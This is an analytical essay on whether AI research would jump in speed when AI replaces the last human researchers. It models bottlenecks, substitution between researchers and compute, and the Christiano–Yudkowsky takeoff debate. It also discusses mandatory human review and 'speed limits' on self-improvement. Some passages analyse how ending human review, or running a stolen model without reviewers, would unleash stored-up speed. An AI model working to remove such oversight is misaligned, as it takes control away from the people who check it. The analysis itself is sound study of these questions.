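Suppose training runs take up 20% of the original time (c = 0.2), AI does 99% of the remaining work (f = 0.99), and it works 1,000 times as fast as people (s = 1,000). A project that would take unaided people 1,000 days then needs 200 days of training runs, eight days of human work and a little under one day of AI work. The total is about 209 days, which makes research 4.79 times as fast as it would be without AI. If AI also takes over the last 1%, the total falls to about 201 days, and research is 4.98 times as fast. Removing the last people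 therefore speeds up research by only 4%, whereas it would make research 11 times as fast if there were no training runs.

The table keeps f at 0.99 and s at 1,000 and changes only c.

| Share AI cannot shorten (c) | Speed before the handover | Speed after the handover | Jump at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 83 | 500 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 91 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 1.2 |
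| 0.2 | 4.79 | 4.98 | 1.04 |

If 10 days of a 1,000-day project are spent waiting (c = 0.01), the jump shrinks from 11-fold to less than twofold. The wait is only 1% of the project when people do all the work, but about half of it once AI has shortened everything else. Research can't go faster than 1/c times the unaided pace, however fast AI becomes, so the limit is five times that pace when c = 0.2.

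If AI had done less of the work beforehand, more of the gain would come at the handover. With AI doing only half of the work beforehand and c still at 0.2, the handover would speed research up from 1.7 times the unaided pace to 4.98 times, a threefold jump. Even if AI had done none of the work beforehand, the jump couldn't exceed fivefold.

Scientists in other fields already see work piling up at the testing stage. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The science journalist Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44% had seen their main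 bottleneck move to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

Checking takes time as well. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found something similar in the messages of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. They went back to it for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise.

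The survey by Codreanu and colleagues relies on scientists' self-reports, and because it recruited them through online panels, it may include too many frequent users of AI. It is also an imperfect guide to AI research. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow, and more chips won't speed that up. Most AI experiments are computer programs, so a company with more chips can run more of them at once or finish each one sooner. The value of c therefore depends partly on how much computing power the company has and how much waiting its researchers can avoid, for example by working on one idea while they test another.

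### Exchanging researchers for computing power

The formula treats c as fixed, but a company can partly substitute one input for the other. Researchers can spend longer analysing old results instead of running a new experiment, or run many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to choose. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is near zero for lorries and drivers, since a second driver is little use without a second lorry, and very high for two brands of petrol.

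A standard formula shows why this number matters so much. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of computing power, both measured as multiples of today's level. If the two are equally important today, research output is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose automation multiplies labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
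|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | No limit |

Below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. Above 1, more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. (At exactly 1 the formula takes a different form, in which output is the square root of K times L.)

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses much more computing power per researcher when researchers become relatively more expensive, it can presumably substitute one for the other easily. When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing power alike, they got an elasticity of 2.58. When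 they instead counted it by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest current models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is practically zero. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research 330 times as productive under the first estimate, but no more productive under the second.

The estimates disagree because they measure computing power differently. The first uses raw computing power, which became much cheaper over the period, and companies used far more of it per researcher. The second uses the number of full-scale experiments a company could afford per researcher, which didn't rise in the same way because the largest models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive. The first estimate is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the second is closer if important results show up only at full scale.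 Because the data cover only four companies, small changes in the figures could also move either estimate considerably.

Estimates for the wider economy fall in between. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) combined many studies of how easily American businesses substitute between workers and machinery or other capital, and estimated a range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the formula above, that puts the ceiling from less than 2 to about 100. These figures come mostly from modest changes in wages and prices, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if one input suddenly grew a thousandfold.

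### How large the first speed-up might be

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that when AI first automates all AI software research, the software would improve at two to 32 times its recent pace, with a central value of eight. They reached this estimate in several ways, but describe their model as very basic and its inputs as a mixture of evidence and guesswork.

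An eightfold speed-up is small compared with the labour that automation could add. As described earlier, Situational Awareness likewise forecast that a workforce 100,000 times as large would speed up progress only about tenfold. So even people who expect a fast takeoff assume that most of the extra labour will not make progress faster. In the formula with c, a limit of eight gives a c of about 0.125, and limits from two to 32 give values from 0.5 down to about 0.03.

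If research kept up an eightfold pace for a year, AI would end the year seven years ahead of its earlier trend. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts calls substantial, but a 32-fold pace would put AI 31 years ahead. The estimate also includes any speed-up before the handover. If AI-assisted researchers were already working three times as fast by then, removing them would multiply the pace by only 2.7 in the eightfold case.

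### Fewer, smaller and less wasteful experiments

People who expect a larger jump reply that c could change, because it reflects how human researchers use their chips, and better researchers might use them much better.

AI might need fewer experiments than people do. Suppose the AI that takes over the last 1% of the work in the 1,000-day project also chooses experiments so well that it needs only a quarter as many. The training runs then take 50 days instead of 200, and the whole project takes about 51. Research runs at almost 20 times the unaided pace instead of five times, and the handover makes it four times as fast instead of 4% faster. For this to happen, the AI must be better than the best people at choosing experiments, which is the kind of work AI has been weakest at. People must also not have been following the AI's advice on experiments before the handover.

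Experiments might also be smaller. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data, so a test with a tenth of each needs about a hundredth of the computing power. Researchers already run such tests and extrapolate from them, and better researchers might learn more from each one. But an improvement on a small model sometimes disappears on a large one. Interconnects points out that a model can also score better on the measure its developers were optimising without becoming more useful, and that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last few per cent without making something else worse.

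Finally, better researchers could waste less computing power. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and keep the chips busy. Interconnects, though sceptical of a fast takeoff, agrees that AI is already helping companies get more out of their chips, which lets them run more and larger experiments. This gain has a limit. If chips do useful work 40% of the time, eliminating all waste makes experiments 2.5 times as fast.

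So far, AI agents working alone have often wasted computing power. The agents that Owen and Bye tested spent part of their 3,000 GPU-hours on repeat runs from which they could learn nothing, and more than a fifth of the runs in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch returned no results. More chips wouldn't have fixed either problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on writing complete research papers, likewise concludes that computing power was not their bottleneck. These failures don't refute the replies, which are about future AI with better judgement than the best people, but they do show that fast, cheap AI can need more experiments than people do.

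Even ideal researchers would have to wait for a full-size training run to finish before they had a new full-size model. More efficient algorithms could shorten the run, but a company in a race may prefer to train a more capable model in the same time. It could avoid much of the delay by improving an existing model, since the later stages of training usually take less time than the first. The speed of progress after the handover would then depend on how much AI researchers could improve existing models without training new ones from scratch.

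## The second condition: the jump must come when humans leave

Progress may not jump when AI replaces the last human researchers, even if AI is far better than people at research by then. If AI has been taking over their work for years, most of the gain will already have come. Christiano has made the best-known case that this will happen. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson.

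### The slightly worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will build the worse version first. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is great at it. Investors also have a reason to pay for the worse version. If training an AI that could take over the world is worth an enormous sum, then six months earlier, training one that could transform the world but not take it over was almost certainly worth half that sum.

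Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most of the economy until it was already extremely powerful, so output might stay on trend until then. If so, the prediction could fail even if AI research had sped up gradually inside AI companies. The pace of research is a more direct measure of what happens when humans leave the loop.

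In a 2021 discussion, Christiano applied the argument to that pace. Researchers can measure how well AI improves AI without human input, and he expected AI to get better at this continuously, as at other tasks. When it takes over from people, it should be improving AI about as fast as they had been. If it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier. Christiano expected AI efficiency to double roughly once a year with people doing the research, and perhaps every six months by the time AI did most of the research.

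Suppose the pace of research by AI alone grows tenfold every year. Compared with human research, it is a tenth as fast one year before it catches up and ten times as fast one year after. A company that hands over its research when the two are equal sees no jump that day, though progress will soon be much faster. To get a tenfold jump, it would have to switch a year late. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if AI passes through the intermediate stages slowly enough for someone to notice, and that person acts on it.

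### When human and AI work add up

A reader of the 2021 debate proposed a simple model of the change:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of AI and t is time. People improve AI at a constant speed h, while AI improves itself at a speed ra, which is proportional to its quality. At first nearly all progress comes from people, and quality rises in a straight line. Later nearly all of it comes from AI, and growth is exponential, but the curve bends smoothly from one to the other.

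Suppose people add ten points of quality a year and r is 0.5, so that AI adds half its own quality each year.

| AI quality (points) | Added by people per year | Added by AI per year | Change in pace if people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | −91% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | −50% |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | −9% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 | −1% |

In this model, removing people never speeds up research, because people and AI never have to wait for each other. It slows research drastically early on and makes almost no difference later.

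Christiano pointed out that his claim about equal speeds is true in this model. AI catches up with people at 20 points, a level that people alone would have taken two years to reach. At its pace at that moment, AI alone would also take two years to add another 20. If r were ten times as large, the stronger feedback would let AI catch up at two points instead of 20, but AI and people would still be equally fast at that moment.

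This result depends on the assumption that even very weak AI contributes a little. Suppose instead that AI contributes nothing until it reaches 20 points, and that r is 5 from then on. When AI reaches that level, its contribution goes from zero to 100 points a year, and the total pace rises from ten to 110, an 11-fold jump. But people are still working when this happens, and removing them afterwards would slow research by 9%. Christiano granted that AI might go this quickly from much slower than people to much faster, but he wanted to know what model led Yudkowsky to expect it.

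### When research needs every step

Much of research doesn't add up in this way. Nobody can run an experiment before someone has designed it, or learn from it before someone has interpreted the results. If people do one of these steps and AI does the rest, the slower side sets the pace:

da/dt = the smaller of h and ra

With the same numbers as before, an AI at 200 points could move at 100 points a year, but research moves at only ten because it has to wait for people. If AI takes over the human step at its own speed, research becomes ten times as fast, or 100 times as fast if the AI is at 2,000 points when it takes over. Under these assumptions, one remaining human step can limit the speed of all the research, and the jump grows the longer people stay.

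This version ignores that companies would surely move people to the step that still needs them. Suppose research has ten steps that take equal amounts of human labour, and AI is 100 times as fast as people. Once AI has taken over nine steps, the whole staff can work on the tenth, so ten times as many projects can get through it and research is ten times as fast as it was without AI. Replacing people on the last step then adds only another factor of ten. If research had 100 equal steps, moving the staff to the last one would bring research close to the AI's own pace, and replacing them would add almost nothing.

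Moving people to the remaining work helps only if they can share it. A company can't speed up a research director's decision a hundredfold by assigning a hundred engineers to it. A jump at the handover is therefore most plausible if the last human step is a judgement that only a few people can make and every project has to wait for.

### Two pictures of self-improvement

In 2022 Christiano discussed these questions with Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Christiano contrasted two ways AI might come to improve itself.

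In Christiano's own picture, which he called the boring one, improving AI is just one kind of work among many, and AI surpasses people at it at about the same time as at other work. He guessed, with what he called made-up numbers, that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it did so at AI research. Within research, AI takes over some parts while people still add value in others, so progress accelerates over several years. The improvements AI makes look like ordinary research, and companies can copy them from one another.

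In the other picture, which Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky held, AI can do only some things but does them far better, faster or more cheaply than people. Early systems gain quickly at first by improving parts of their own design, then slow down because they rely on other parts that people designed and that they can't improve. Eventually, perhaps because of a single innovation, AI can improve enough of its design to keep going by itself. Until then, people do most of the research, and the world looks much as it does today.

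The second picture satisfies the second condition, because people do most of the work until shortly before AI can do it without them. Christiano thought in 2022 that events already favoured the first picture, because models that wrote mediocre code were making engineers somewhat more productive long before the models could replace them. METR later estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Salvaggio notes that this estimate is very uncertain, but it also fits the first picture. Soares replied to Christiano that he didn't hold the second picture. He expected sudden gains in ability, but not mainly because of self-improvement.

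Christiano also made a prediction that could help distinguish between these views. He expected that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and his median guess was a trillion. His view would be less likely to be right if AI transformed research while remaining of little use elsewhere.

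### The point at which improvement feeds itself

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Let k be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, on average. If k is below 1, a single improvement eventually produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 improvements if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

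In his 2021 comments on *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky accepted that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, but he denied that this gives anyone much time. The gap might be a month or an hour. He compared it to the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. The physicists who built it in Chicago had a pile that could almost do so only an hour earlier. Raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 is enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

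The arithmetic of k is also a reason to expect a more gradual change. If people keep supplying new ideas, AI with a k of 0.9 eventually turns each one into ten improvements, so research speeds up a great deal before k reaches 1. Growth is also slow when k is just above 1. With a k of 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes about 693 rounds to double. A round takes neutrons a fraction of a second, but if a round of AI research takes a week, doubling takes about 13 years.

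A jump therefore requires k to rise well above 1 in a short time, or rounds to be very short. One big innovation might raise k from 0.5 to 1.5, and ten rounds later a round would bring 58 times as many improvements as the first. Christiano thought that research would pass k = 1 well before takeoff, with people still involved, and would keep accelerating at a rate predictable from the earlier pace of human research, so he did not consider k = 1 the important threshold.

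Passing Yudkowsky's threshold of k = 1 is also a different event from the handover. Above it, AI's improvements lead to enough new ones that research can sustain itself without human ideas, but people can stay and contribute a shrinking share, as in the model where contributions add up. Their departure would speed up research if every round had needed their approval. If a round took a week with people and an hour without them, the same k would produce growth 168 times as fast after they left.

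### Abilities that arrive together

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's argument from humans and chimpanzees. He wrote that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so the ability to do science could leap ahead as a side effect. Engineers try to make AI useful at every stage, and qualities that people deliberately improve tend to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the main lesson. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change brought a huge range of abilities, so such changes must exist. He also asked who had built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

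Soares suggested that the threshold to watch might be whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees did not, and that self-improvement would add to the effect of crossing it. Bensinger argued that AI may become able to do all the sciences at nearly the same time if it acquires the equivalent of the mental equipment humans use for them. People didn't evolve separate faculties for astrophysics and biochemistry. The same equipment was enough for all the sciences, most of which appeared within a few centuries. Founding a new field is also a step from nothing to something, and discoveries in one field often open up others.

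In AI research, this would mean that AI takes over the last human tasks all at about the same time: choosing projects, interpreting odd results and judging finished work. So far, AI's abilities have arrived separately. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can do a physicist's day-long calculation for under three dollars but still makes basic mistakes in designing experiments. Bensinger could reply that today's AI lacks the general ability he has in mind. He may be right, but then current evidence can hardly test the idea.

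One reader of the 2021 debate illustrated the idea with a steam locomotive that lacks an essential part. People can push it at perhaps one kilometre an hour. With the part in place, it accelerates to 100 and never runs steadily at 20. Another reader replied that steam engines developed gradually. The first were slow, inefficient pumps that couldn't have moved their own weight, and it took a long series of inventors to make them powerful. Both are right about their own examples. Removing a part from a finished engine shows how much the engine depends on it, but inventors seldom finish everything else before adding the one part that makes the machine work. A third reader imagined Yudkowsky answering that even a poor first version can have an enormous effect. The first atomic bombs did, although later ones were far more powerful.

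### A faster method may come later

Horse breeding suggests that a jump could also come from a change of method. Breeders have made horses about a quarter faster since the middle of the 19th century, but a forecast of transport based on their progress would have missed cars and aircraft. In a discussion of this example, a reader argued that a sudden change requires only that people discover a faster method after a slower one, because the pace of progress leaps when they switch.

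Christiano agreed that people often find faster methods later, but he thought that this seldom causes a jump. A method that improves faster usually starts out worse than its rival, and overall progress speeds up only after it overtakes that rival. As far as he knew, cars replaced horses slowly, and there were many bad cars before there were good ones. He allowed for exceptions, such as a technology whose fixed costs are so high that a small version isn't worth building. For computer algorithms, he guessed that about a tenth of the progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps.

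The reader replied that a bad start could make the change more sudden. While the new method is worse, few people invest in it, so it has plenty of room to improve when money and talent arrive. And if a few inventions have enormous effects, jumps can matter a lot even if they are rare.

At the handover, the slower method would be research by people with AI assistance, and the faster one would be research by AI alone. In the example where AI's unaided pace grows tenfold a year, a company that switched a year late would see its pace jump tenfold. Such a delay seems unlikely in 2026, when Epoch and others already test how well agents do AI research by themselves. A new kind of AI would be harder to anticipate. Soares said in 2018 that the central disagreement was over where the main gains would come from. He expected them to come from new systems on much steeper learning curves, rather than from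 existing systems continuing along theirs.

### How the last tasks fall

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thinks that smooth progress so far is weak evidence about the handover because, he says, the people who expected a jump always expected it when AI became able to do AI research and improve itself. The smoothness has mildly surprised him, but he would bet at two to one that Christiano's prediction about the economy will fail, because AI seems to be becoming powerful much faster than it is producing economic value. He thinks much faster growth will probably come from taking people out of the loop completely.

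Someone objected that it was hard to imagine a "magical threshold" between AI doing 99.99% of a person's work and AI doing all of it. By the formula for J, the factor by which removing the last people speeds up research, automating that last 0.01% would make research 11 times as fast only if AI were about 100,000 times as fast as people. But the objection depends on AI reaching 99.99% first. Habryka could be right if a single new model raised AI's share from 80% to 100%.

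The table below compares two ways the last human work could disappear. In both cases, people start with 80% of the work, and AI is 100 times as fast as they are. Their share falls by the same number of percentage points every half-year in the first case and halves every half-year in the second. The pace is a multiple of what people would achieve without AI.

| Year | People's share, steady fall | Pace | People's share, halving | Pace |
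|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.2 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.9 | 20% | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 2.5 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.6 | 5% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 13% | 7.0 | 2.5% | 29 |
| 3 | 0% | 100 | 1.25% | 45 |

When people's share of the work falls steadily, research becomes 14 times as fast in the last half-year, although AI takes over no more work then than in any earlier half-year. Automating the first tasks saves little time because people still have most of the work to do, but the last tasks account for nearly all the remaining delay. Automating tasks gradually therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual acceleration. When people's share instead halves every half-year, the pace nearly doubles every half-year at first, and removing the last people in year 3 would make research only 2.2 times as fast.

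The steady fall roughly matches the timing of an earlier forecast by Tom Davidson. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI to go from doing 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. But that forecast covers the whole economy, and AI research could follow a different path.

Christiano's view requires something close to the halving case, in which people hand over the hardest-to-automate work in ever smaller pieces. Soares and Bensinger expect AI to gain abilities that could eliminate a large remaining share of human work all at once. Yudkowsky's k depends on how much AI can build on its own improvements, so his argument doesn't require the remaining share to be any particular size, but a single innovation that pushed k well past 1 might also take over most of the human work. In the argument about faster methods, the remaining share could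 be large simply because nobody had seriously tried to do without people. Habryka's position is compatible with any of these, as long as people are still slowing research when full automation arrives.

### The handover may take years

Cotra's test for full automation shows why the handover may not be a single moment, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. In the Planned Obsolescence post described earlier, she says she would count AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and a stricter or looser figure would change the date of the milestone.

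In every major industry so far, output would fall to zero if people were removed. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval ones, but the machines would sit idle without people to run them. Cotra thinks AI research is in the same position for now. If agents replaced everyone, they would probably get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, and wouldn't be totally shocked if AI could already keep research going very slowly.

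Cotra expects AI to reach this bare adequacy within the next couple of years. She expects parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, a couple of years after that. Supremacy, where people only get in the way, might follow within another year. On these guesses, AI could manage without people about three years before it would do better without them.

A company that passes the 25% test would still be slower without its staff. If it dismissed them all that day, it might make nine or ten months' worth of progress in the next year. Removing people speeds up research only after supremacy, and the jump would be large only if the company had kept them long after they became a hindrance. Cotra expects AI to accelerate progress massively, but she expects this at parity, when there would effectively be millions of researchers instead of thousands and humans would still be better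 at many important subtasks.

The test is also hard to carry out. No company would hand its research to AI that could barely cope, so Cotra thinks AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. The result would also depend on how long the test lasted. In the first week, experiments that people had planned would still be running, so AI might seem to manage well. A lack of good new ideas might show up only months later.

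People may also keep a kind of work that doesn't appear on any list of tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that even automating 100% of tasks won't cause a discontinuity in most cognitive jobs. He expects that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. Anthropic's measurements still put the highest of its automation levels at 0%. If Narayanan is right, research will still have a human bottleneck, which rules out a jump for as long as it lasts. But the tighter the bottleneck, the greater the gain would be if AI later learned to do that work.

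### People kept in the loop by rule

People might also stay because a law or a company policy requires it. Narayanan would welcome this, because he considers the human bottleneck essential for keeping control of AI. He thinks research done without people is a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed related rules. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on reducing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on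 AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, which it may lengthen. Amodei said that models can't yet build their successors without people but could become able to "in the near future".

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines that AI might need six more generations of models to become dangerously capable. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

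A waiting period mostly postpones a speed-up without making it larger. Suppose a new model would make research 50% faster. If the company waits 14 days to use it, it loses seven days' worth of progress at the old pace, then gets the same 50% speed-up. A larger gain could build up only if the company finished several new models before the first wait was over. The rule also keeps the newest AI out of capability research but doesn't require people to stay involved.

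A rule that requires human approval has a different effect. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists one among Amodei's proposals, mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a company's internal training as well as its releases. The table shows what could happen if every research cycle had to include four days of human review, while the AI's part of the cycle also took four days at first but halved every six months.

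| Year | AI's part of the cycle (days) | Cycle with human review (days) | Speed-up if the review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 17 times |

Over two years the AI becomes 16 times as fast, but research as a whole doesn't double in speed because the review holds back most of the gain. If the company or the government then abolished the rule in one day, research would become 17 times as fast. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a claim from Amodei's essays, but it may be the simplest way to meet the second condition. It requires only that AI keep getting faster while the rule stays the same, without any threshold or undiscovered method. Christiano also found a fast takeoff more plausible if it came from "various frictions" than from the nature of AI itself.

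The stored-up gain would be smaller if the rule applied everywhere, because slower research would also delay the improvements that make AI faster. It would be largest for a company that obeyed the rule while competitors or new chips kept making better AI available to it. The AI would also have to work well without the review. If the reviewers had been catching serious mistakes, removing the review would shorten each cycle but might not bring more progress.

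A permanent rule would not produce a jump, and a government could lift a temporary one in stages. In the example, cutting the review in year 2 from four days to two would make research 1.9 times as fast, and cutting it again to one day would speed it up by a further factor of 1.8. Someone could check the results before each cut. A sudden jump is more likely if review ends without a plan, for instance because a court strikes down the rule, a company ignores it, or a thief takes the model and runs it without reviewers.

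## The baseline shift: how far AI has already sped up AI research

By the time AI takes over AI research, hardly anyone will be doing that research without AI. Researchers will be using the best systems available, so they will work faster than unaided researchers ever did, and probably faster than the AI-assisted researchers of 2026. This increase in pace before the handover is called the baseline shift. Any speedup from removing humans has to be measured from the faster pace, but forecasts of a jump often compare AI working alone with people working alone. Situational Awareness, for example, compares its automated workforce with a few hundred human researchers.

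### Splitting a thousandfold gain

Suppose AI alone does research 1,000 times as fast as unaided people, and that it already does 99% of the work when the last people leave. By the formulas for T and J, research just before the handover is about 91 times as fast as unaided research, and the handover speeds it up by another factor of 11. The total gain is about ten doublings, of which about six and a half come before the handover and three and a half come from it.

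The choice of baseline matters even more when the discontinuity is measured in years. If the new pace lasts one year, AI makes as much progress in that year as unaided people would make in 1,000, which is a discontinuity of 999 years relative to unaided research. But at the pace just before the handover, AI-assisted researchers would have needed only 11 years to make the same progress, so relative to that pace the discontinuity is about ten years.

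The faster pace also has to last long enough to count as a trend. AI Impacts starts a new trend only after two surprising results in a row. If research reached 91 times the unaided pace only a few weeks before the handover, the company might not have released any models from that period, and most of the thousandfold gain would look like one jump in the record. The table compares a company where AI helps from early on with one where it helps little until late. In both, AI is 1,000 times as fast as people at whatever it does. The table again gives the pace as a multiple of the unaided pace.

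| Year | AI's share of the work, early help | Pace | AI's share of the work, late help | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 90% | 9.9 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 99% | 91 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

If AI help comes early, research speeds up by factors of two, five, nine and 11 in successive years, so the year of the handover is not very different from the year before. If the help comes late, research speeds up by 25% over the first three years combined and then 800-fold in the last year.

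AI can also do most of the work and still help little if it isn't much faster than people. If it does 99% of the work at twice human speed, research is only about twice as fast as it would be without AI. A new model that did all the work 1,000 times as fast as people would then make research 505 times as fast as it was with the earlier AI.

### Where would the curve bend?

Christiano discussed this problem with LessWrong readers when he published his case for a continuous takeoff in 2018. He thought they disagreed mainly about the period before very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, whereas people who expected a fast takeoff seemed to picture a world much like that of 2018. Another commenter similarly described the dispute between Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as being about whether an early version, nearly as good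 in every strategically important respect, would come before full AGI.

One reader found Christiano's framing helpful but still felt that recursive self-improvement had to be different in kind, and that it should change the shape of the curve even if it didn't cause a jump. A second reader asked why, and imagined an AI noticing that it runs on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips, and deciding to design better ones. By the time an AI could do that, this reader argued, people would already be working as hard as they could on better TPUs and using all their slightly less general systems to look for other things to improve. The second reader found it hard to see what the new AI would add that could bend the curve.

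The first reader answered that it would be very odd if the benefits of self-improvement happened to fall exactly on an existing curve, but admitted that many real curves are oddly steady. Scientific papers, patents, computing power and economic output have all grown at regular rates for decades, whatever people did in the meantime. Someone else posted a chart of a trend that had followed a straight line for 150 years, through two world wars. A sceptic pointed out that this line was straight on a linear scale, while economic growth is straight only on a logarithmic one, and asked why both should support the same intuition. The reply was that a simple pattern on any simple scale is surprising in such a messy world.

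Both sides of the original exchange can be right. In the early-help case above, weaker systems have already brought most of the gain, so the handover itself doesn't stand out much, as the second reader expected. But the curve still bends, because the pace grows by a larger factor every year. The bend comes from gradually automating the work and would be there even if the last people never left. The long straight lines don't do much to settle the question, since people were doing the research throughout the period they cover.

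### When the baseline would not rise

The baseline stays the same if researchers use AI constantly but get no more done. This could happen because AI makes so many mistakes that checking its work takes all the time it saves. In that case, a later, more reliable model could bring a large gain all at once. It could also happen because AI speeds up a step that wasn't holding research back. Suppose an experiment takes two days to code and occupies a company's chips for ten, and engineers code the next experiment while the current one runs. Neither coding it in one day nor removing the engineers would speed up research, because the chips are already busy all the time. An unchanged baseline is therefore evidence for a coming jump only if research is limited by how fast people work.

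A company could also keep its best model from its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company found early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, though increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. But withholding a model would produce a jump at the handover only if the company trusted it to run research alone before trusting it to assist people, which seems backwards. Secrecy between companies, which a reader raised in the 2018 discussion, is more plausible. If one company got far ahead and told nobody, its own staff would see research accelerate gradually, but outsiders would see a jump when the news came out.

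The baseline would also fail to rise in time if a single breakthrough made AI both useful as an assistant and able to work alone. Another reader of Christiano's essay suggested how this might happen. Some methods need far more steps than others as a problem gets bigger. Sorting a million items by comparing every item with every other takes on the order of a trillion comparisons, while a good method takes about 20 million. If people had been using the wrong kind of method on the last obstacle to self-improvement, finding the right one could turn a useless AI researcher into a superb one, especially if the necessary chips already existed.

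Christiano asked for an example. He knew of no such discovery with a large economic effect, and said that even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The reader could offer only an unpublished result from their own research that was unlikely to be commercially useful. The reader agreed that such leaps are rare on problems many people care about, because people have usually found a nearly optimal method already, but thought they were more common on the many problems that few people have studied. AI research was arguably in the second group for much of its history, but it no longer is. Even after such a breakthrough, a company would probably give the new model to its staff first, so the pace of research would leap while people were still in the loop.

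### Code, agents and experiments

By late 2026 the largest AI companies had begun to publish how much their researchers use AI. Anthropic reports that in May its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as write it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

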